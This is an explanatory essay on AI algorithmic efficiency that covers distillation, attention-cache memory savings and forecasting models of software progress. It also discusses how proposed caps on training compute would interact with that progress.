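The improvement in small models probably comes partly from better designs and cleaner text, and partly from training on text written by stronger models. To measure each part, researchers could train models of the same size every year, with and without text from the latest stronger model, and see whether the performance gap between the two groups widens.

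Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a small model released in December 2025, scored 90.4% on GPQA Diamond and cost $3 per million output tokens. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the previous generation's large model, released earlier that year, scored 86.4% and cost $10. Google had said that it used distillation for the previous generation's Flash models. A small model can outperform the previous generation's large model even if the gap between small and large models stays the same within each generation.

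However, Dan Busbridge and colleagues at Apple fitted scaling laws for distillation in 2025 and found that a student can get worse when its teacher becomes too strong for it to imitate. A very small model can also store only a limited number of facts, so the required size can't keep falling 4x a year indefinitely.

### Counting the teacher's compute

The compute that distillation saves depends on whether the total includes the teacher. Suppose a student needs 3 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a score that would take 10^25 FLOP without a teacher, about the same ratio as for DistilBERT. Training the teacher took another 10^25 FLOP. The teacher has 400 billion active parameters, and generating 100 billion tokens for the student adds 8 × 10^22 FLOP.

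| What the count includes | Compute per student | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training only | 3 × 10^23 | 33x |
| Also generating the teacher's outputs | 3.8 × 10^23 | 26x |
| Also a tenth of the teacher's training | 1.4 × 10^24 | 7x |
| Also all of the teacher's training | 1.04 × 10^25 | 0.96x |

The first two rows apply to a developer that already has a teacher or can buy access to one. Estimates based on each model's own training run, such as Scher's catch-up rates, usually follow the first row. The third row applies to a company that makes ten students from one teacher. In the last row, a company trains a teacher to produce a single student, and distillation saves nothing. Busbridge and colleagues similarly found in experiments that distillation beat ordinary training, up to a certain compute budget, if a teacher already existed or would serve many students. Otherwise, training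 the small model directly was better.

The same problem affects price series, because a developer can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run. It can distil a larger model into a smaller one or, as Meta did with Llama 2 7B, train a small model on extra text. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model by a factor of ten takes roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute.

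Suppose a model took 10^24 FLOP to train and uses 10^15 FLOP per answer. An equally good model that uses 10^14 FLOP per answer would take 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP to train. The second model uses less compute in total only after 10 to 110 billion answers, so a company would train it only if it had enough customers. Growing demand can therefore cut prices tenfold without any new algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues' adjustments for hardware and competition do not remove this effect, so some of the 3x annual gain they estimate may come from larger training runs.

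### Savings in attention memory

Some gains in serving efficiency hardly affect training compute. When a language model generates text, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token in every attention head of every layer. The key helps determine how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information the token passes on. Caching these vectors avoids recalculating them for each new token, but the cache grows with the length of the text, and each conversation needs its own.

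The original Transformer stores separate keys and values for each head. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, makes all heads share one set. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, this made long contexts practical but worsened performance, and later designs recovered most of the loss. Grouped-query attention is a compromise in which each group of heads shares a set. Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compresses the keys and values of all heads into one short vector and learns to reconstruct each head's keys and values from it.

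The essay gives no figure for the value of these designs, but the memory they save follows from a model's dimensions. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head uses vectors of 128 numbers. Its latent attention stores 576 numbers per token in each layer. At 16 bits per number, the alternatives would compare as follows:

| Design | Numbers stored per token and layer | Cache for 128,000 tokens |
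|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for each head | 32,768 | 512 gigabytes |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 32 gigabytes |
| Latent attention | 576 | 9 gigabytes |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 4 gigabytes |

A smaller cache lets the same chips serve more people at once. Suppose a server has 400 gigabytes left for caches after loading the model, and each conversation is 32,000 tokens long. The server can hold 50 conversations with grouped-query attention and 177 with latent attention. It reads about the same amount of memory on each pass either way, but produces 3.5 times as many tokens with latent attention. As long as the chips spend most of their time waiting for memory, the cost per token falls by nearly the same factor.

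The 6ND rule does not capture this gain. During training, the model processes all the tokens of a text together, so it does not need to keep a cache from one token to the next. The two designs need almost the same training compute to reach a given loss. In the cost formula for answers, the gain appears as higher utilisation, because the chip does more arithmetic for each byte it reads.

DeepSeek reported that its V2 model needed 93.3% less cache than the company's previous large model and could generate text up to 5.76 times faster. The models' dimensions imply that the new attention design made the cache 5.6x smaller, and storing each number in about 6 bits instead of 16 reduced it by another 2.7x. V2 was also a mixture of experts, unlike its predecessor, so the increase in speed has several causes.

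The total gain from shrinking the cache is limited. In the example above, grouped-query attention saves 480 of the original 512 gigabytes, and latent attention saves another 23. Once the cache takes up little memory compared with the model's parameters, shrinking it further hardly lowers the cost of an answer, unless people start giving models much longer texts.

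## What forecasts assume about future gains

Most forecasting models combine all gains from algorithms and data into one number, software efficiency. Few include the limits of individual sources of gains, such as how far developers can shrink the attention cache. The models make different assumptions about what drives growth in software efficiency and whether that growth ends.

### A constant rate, harder ideas or a ceiling

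The simplest forecasts multiply efficiency by the same factor every year. Ajeya Cotra assumed this kind of steady progress in her 2020 forecast of when transformative AI might arrive. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she says she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component and relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. Her median date was around 2050. Epoch AI cites an argument that this may have been over a decade too late because she underestimated software progress.

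Other models tie progress to research. Whitfill and colleagues use the equation

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

If research effort E, measured by the compute used for experiments, grows at a steady rate g, software efficiency A ends up growing at the rate λg/β, where λ sets how much extra effort helps and β sets how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Steady efficiency growth in the past may therefore reflect steadily growing research budgets. If those budgets stopped growing, progress would slow even if efficiency were still far from any limit.

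*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI could affect the economy, uses research spending as E and adds a ceiling. It multiplies the growth rate by

(log S_max − log S) / (log S_max − log S_0)

where S is current efficiency, S_0 is efficiency at the start of 2025 and S_max is the ceiling. By default the ceiling is 10,000 times the starting level, so this factor halves growth once efficiency has risen 100-fold.

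Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) models the period after AI systems take over AI research. Compute stays fixed, but research labour grows because better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers. The result depends mainly on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. Forethought assumes r falls steadily and reaches zero at a ceiling on efficiency 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away. With its median values, a starting r of 1.2 and a ceiling 11 orders of magnitude away, r drops below 1 after efficiency has risen about 70x, and progress then slows.

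These assumptions soon lead to very different results, even if efficiency starts out growing 3x a year in every case:

| Assumption | Gain after 5 years | Gain after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 243x | 59,000x |
| Ceiling at 10^12 | 146x | 8,600x |
| Ceiling at 10^4 (*GATE*'s default) | 63x | 610x |
| Ceiling at 50 (*GATE*'s minimum) | 19x | 40x |
| Ideas get harder, research effort stays constant | 32x | 200x |

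(The ceiling rows use *GATE*'s formula and leave out ideas getting harder. The last row has no ceiling and uses a β of 0.25, Forethought's median.)

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, compute for experiments, and research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. In the model, progress levels off at an assumed limit of intelligence. The group's previous model had no diminishing returns, so if AI assistance doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever. Correcting this mistake and lowering the estimated benefit of early AI assistance together delayed the median date for fully automated coding by about two years. For comparison, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, moved his own median about a year and a half earlier in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from late 2029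 to mid-2028.

In August the group changed its forecasting model again. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the forecasting model now includes the time needed to train new AI models before they benefit from better software, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely. It still assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, another of the forecasters, guesses that modelling data separately would push the forecast later.

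None of these models includes the possibility that one channel runs out while the others continue. A ceiling or a positive β slows total gains gradually, but gains from a bounded channel can stop quite suddenly. For example, if efficiency grew 3x a year and lower precision supplied a third of the doublings, the rate would drop to about 2.1x once precision could go no lower.

### A five-year example

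To estimate how far efficiency will rise in five years, a forecaster could use the 3x rate estimated from past models, or the rates from the small-scale experiments that varied data and model recipes separately. They might also allow for one more halving of precision, from 8 bits to 4.

| Calculation | Gain after five years |
|---|---|
| 3x a year | 243x |
| 1.51x a year for data and 1.24x for model recipes, multiplied | 23x |
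| The same, with one halving of precision | 46x at most |
| Measured joint rate of 1.57x for data and recipes | About 10x |

The 46x figure is too high even for the gains it includes, because the gains from data and recipes don't fully multiply and 4-bit training has so far yielded less than 2x. It also mixes savings in operations with savings in time.

The 243x and 10x figures also measure different things. The 3x rate is based on the loss of published models and includes gains from larger training runs, while the 1.57x rate is based on benchmark scores in very small runs. Neither measures current progress at the largest companies.

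The lower figures leave out reinforcement learning, which could raise them a lot. Epoch AI puts the gain from early reasoning models at roughly 10x on some benchmarks. Another gain of that size would turn the 10x into about 100x if the two multiplied fully. But the first gain has already happened, and nobody has shown that reinforcement learning can provide another one every five years.

Gains that depend on scale could also raise the forecast figures. If training compute keeps growing 4.1x a year, the largest runs will use almost 1,200 times as much compute in five years. Under Tian and colleagues' fitted formula, this would roughly double the advantage of a sparse model over a dense one. A forecast should include this doubling only if it measures gains against a dense model.

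Informal estimates allow a far wider range. Anson Ho's best guess of 10x a year compounds to 100,000x over five years, and his 80% interval of 2x to 50x a year compounds to between 32x and about 300 million x. A forecast should therefore show the whole range.

### How much room is left

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that better software could increase effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. This rough research note starts by comparing AI training with human learning. A lifetime of human learning takes about 10^24 FLOP by one estimate, and Forethought assumed that training a then-hypothetical GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of the model's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, AI training would be five orders of magnitude less efficient than human learning.

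The note then adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for improvements on the brain. Forethought's later paper lists them:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Gain |
|---|---|
| Far more training data for the brain's size | 10–100,000x |
| Spending all learning time on relevant material | 3–10x |
| Better teaching material | 3–300x |
| Removing the brain's physical constraints | 3–100x |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3–10x |
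| Better basic learning algorithms | 3–30x |
| Direct communication between AI systems | 3–10x |

Multiplying the low ends gives about 4 orders of magnitude, and multiplying the high ends gives 14. Forethought reduces the 14 to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. Adding the original five orders of magnitude gives a range of 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12.

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter to the brain. The brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but processes only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. Forethought acknowledges that the brain may follow a completely different rule. Also, AI developers already know how to balance data and parameters, so they could get this gain only after finding a learning algorithm about as good as the brain's.

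The first five orders of magnitude depend heavily on the assumed size of the training run. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the largest run so far used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If a model trained with that much compute matched a human expert, the gap to human learning would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of 5. The later paper assumes 10^28 FLOP for the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research, which gives a gap of 4 orders of magnitude.

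Forethought's estimate seems to conflict with the evidence that existing methods are approaching their limits. A developer with 41% utilisation who already trains in 4 bits can gain at most about 10x from perfect utilisation and 1-bit arithmetic together. Those savings wouldn't count towards the 12 orders of magnitude, because they don't reduce the number of operations. At 10^22 FLOP, the fitted formula for sparsity implies less than a further 2x gain beyond the sparsest models in the earlier comparison. Stricter filtering uses up a finite stock of text.

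Both views can be right, because Forethought's estimate is mostly about methods nobody has found yet. The brain is decent evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, though the figure of 10^24 FLOP for its learning excludes the evolution that shaped it before birth. The brain's efficiency is not evidence of how soon researchers could match it. Forethought also notes that the gains it estimates would far exceed any on record. The largest it could find was a 100-fold gain over three years in the training efficiency of GPT-2-level models.

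*GATE*'s default ceiling of 10^4 is eight orders of magnitude lower than Forethought's estimate, but it has no firmer basis. Epoch AI calls the parameter highly speculative, and its paper gives 10^4 in one place and 10^5 in another. In one of its rough arguments, Epoch AI estimates the minimum compute for a good image classifier at about 10^11 FLOP. A leading classifier used 4 × 10^21 FLOP, which would allow a gain of more than 10^10. At 3x a year, the total gain would reach 10^4 in about eight years and 10^12 in 25, so the choice of ceiling matters much more for long forecasts than for short ones.

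### If training compute stops growing

In its 2026 notes on scale-dependent algorithms, Forethought uses an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' study to estimate how much slower progress would have been without larger training runs. Between 2017 and 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the amounts of compute developers actually used, so the compute needed for a given loss halved about every 7 months. At a constant 10^18 FLOP, efficiency rose only 155-fold, and the compute needed halved about every 13 months.

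The second figure still overstates steady progress, because most of the 155x gain comes from the one-time switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. Neither figure includes post-training.

Progress at constant training compute matters for a software intelligence explosion because compute would hardly grow during one. Forethought argues that if this progress is half as fast, r is half as large, which could very plausibly prevent an explosion. With Forethought's other median values, each doubling of efficiency is about 3% quicker than the one before if r is 1.2, but 15% slower if r is 0.6.

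However, Forethought's median of 1.2 already includes a correction of this kind. The 2025 paper multiplied r by 9/16 because efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months when measured at fixed performance, and every 9 months when measured without holding performance fixed. The newer language-model figures imply a factor of 7/13, which is almost the same. Halving the 1.2 again would count the effect twice.

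Making every step longer by the same proportion would slow progress but not stop it from accelerating, because only a change in r can turn acceleration into deceleration. Forethought expects data quality to become harder to improve once it exceeds the best human work, which might make every step take 50% longer. Steps that would otherwise take 12, 9 and 7 months would then take 18, 13.5 and 10.5 months.

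Scale-dependence could also make an explosion more likely. In an example from Forethought's 2026 notes, training runs grow from 10^27 to 10^32 FLOP before the explosion begins, and AI systems then find many methods that were unavailable at the smaller scale. This possibility weakens the evidence for a slow rate but is not itself evidence for a fast one.

Writing for Epoch AI, Anson Ho describes two corrections to estimates of r. Some estimates assume software progress of 3x a year. His own guess of 10x implies about twice as many doublings a year, which would raise r. But if much of that progress came from larger training runs, r should be lower when compute stays fixed. On these rough numbers, the two corrections nearly cancel. Ho concludes that an explosion is less likely than he used to think, though still possible, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in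 one year at about 15%.

One reply is that automated researchers might find new sources of efficiency gains, such as many small improvements that work at any scale, or methods that look poor in small tests but scale very well. Ho thinks this would be hard, since human researchers would probably have found such methods already if it were easy. Testing ideas also takes compute, and Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that looked good at small scale but not at large scale.

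The argument that progress could rely less on scaling compute is stronger for data. Ho notes that AI systems might make rapid progress by building better reinforcement-learning environments, which may depend less on larger training runs. Lifland similarly argues in the AI Futures Project's 2025 post that a company with abundant AI labour could shift towards research that needs less compute. No experiment has tested whether such research could replace the gains from scale, and models still need compute to train in these environments.

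### What this means for compute caps

Some proposals to slow AI development would limit the size of training runs. One draft international agreement discussed by Forethought would cap them at 10^24 FLOP. It would also restrict AI research, because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after five years, a run at the cap would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using today's methods. If the compute needed instead halves every 13 months, the capped run would match one of only about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

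Forethought concludes that a hard cap would be more effective than earlier estimates suggested, and that banning research would be less necessary. That conclusion is reasonable if future gains depend on scale as past gains in pretraining did. But developers could still improve their data under a cap and train small models on the outputs of existing, stronger models.

The opposite policy lets compute grow and tries to slow algorithmic progress. In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, training runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Forethought doubts that this would work, because scale-dependent improvements become easier to notice as runs grow. Delay could also make a discovery more disruptive, because a method that raises efficiency 3x today might raise it 100x all at once if researchers first found it when training runs were much larger.
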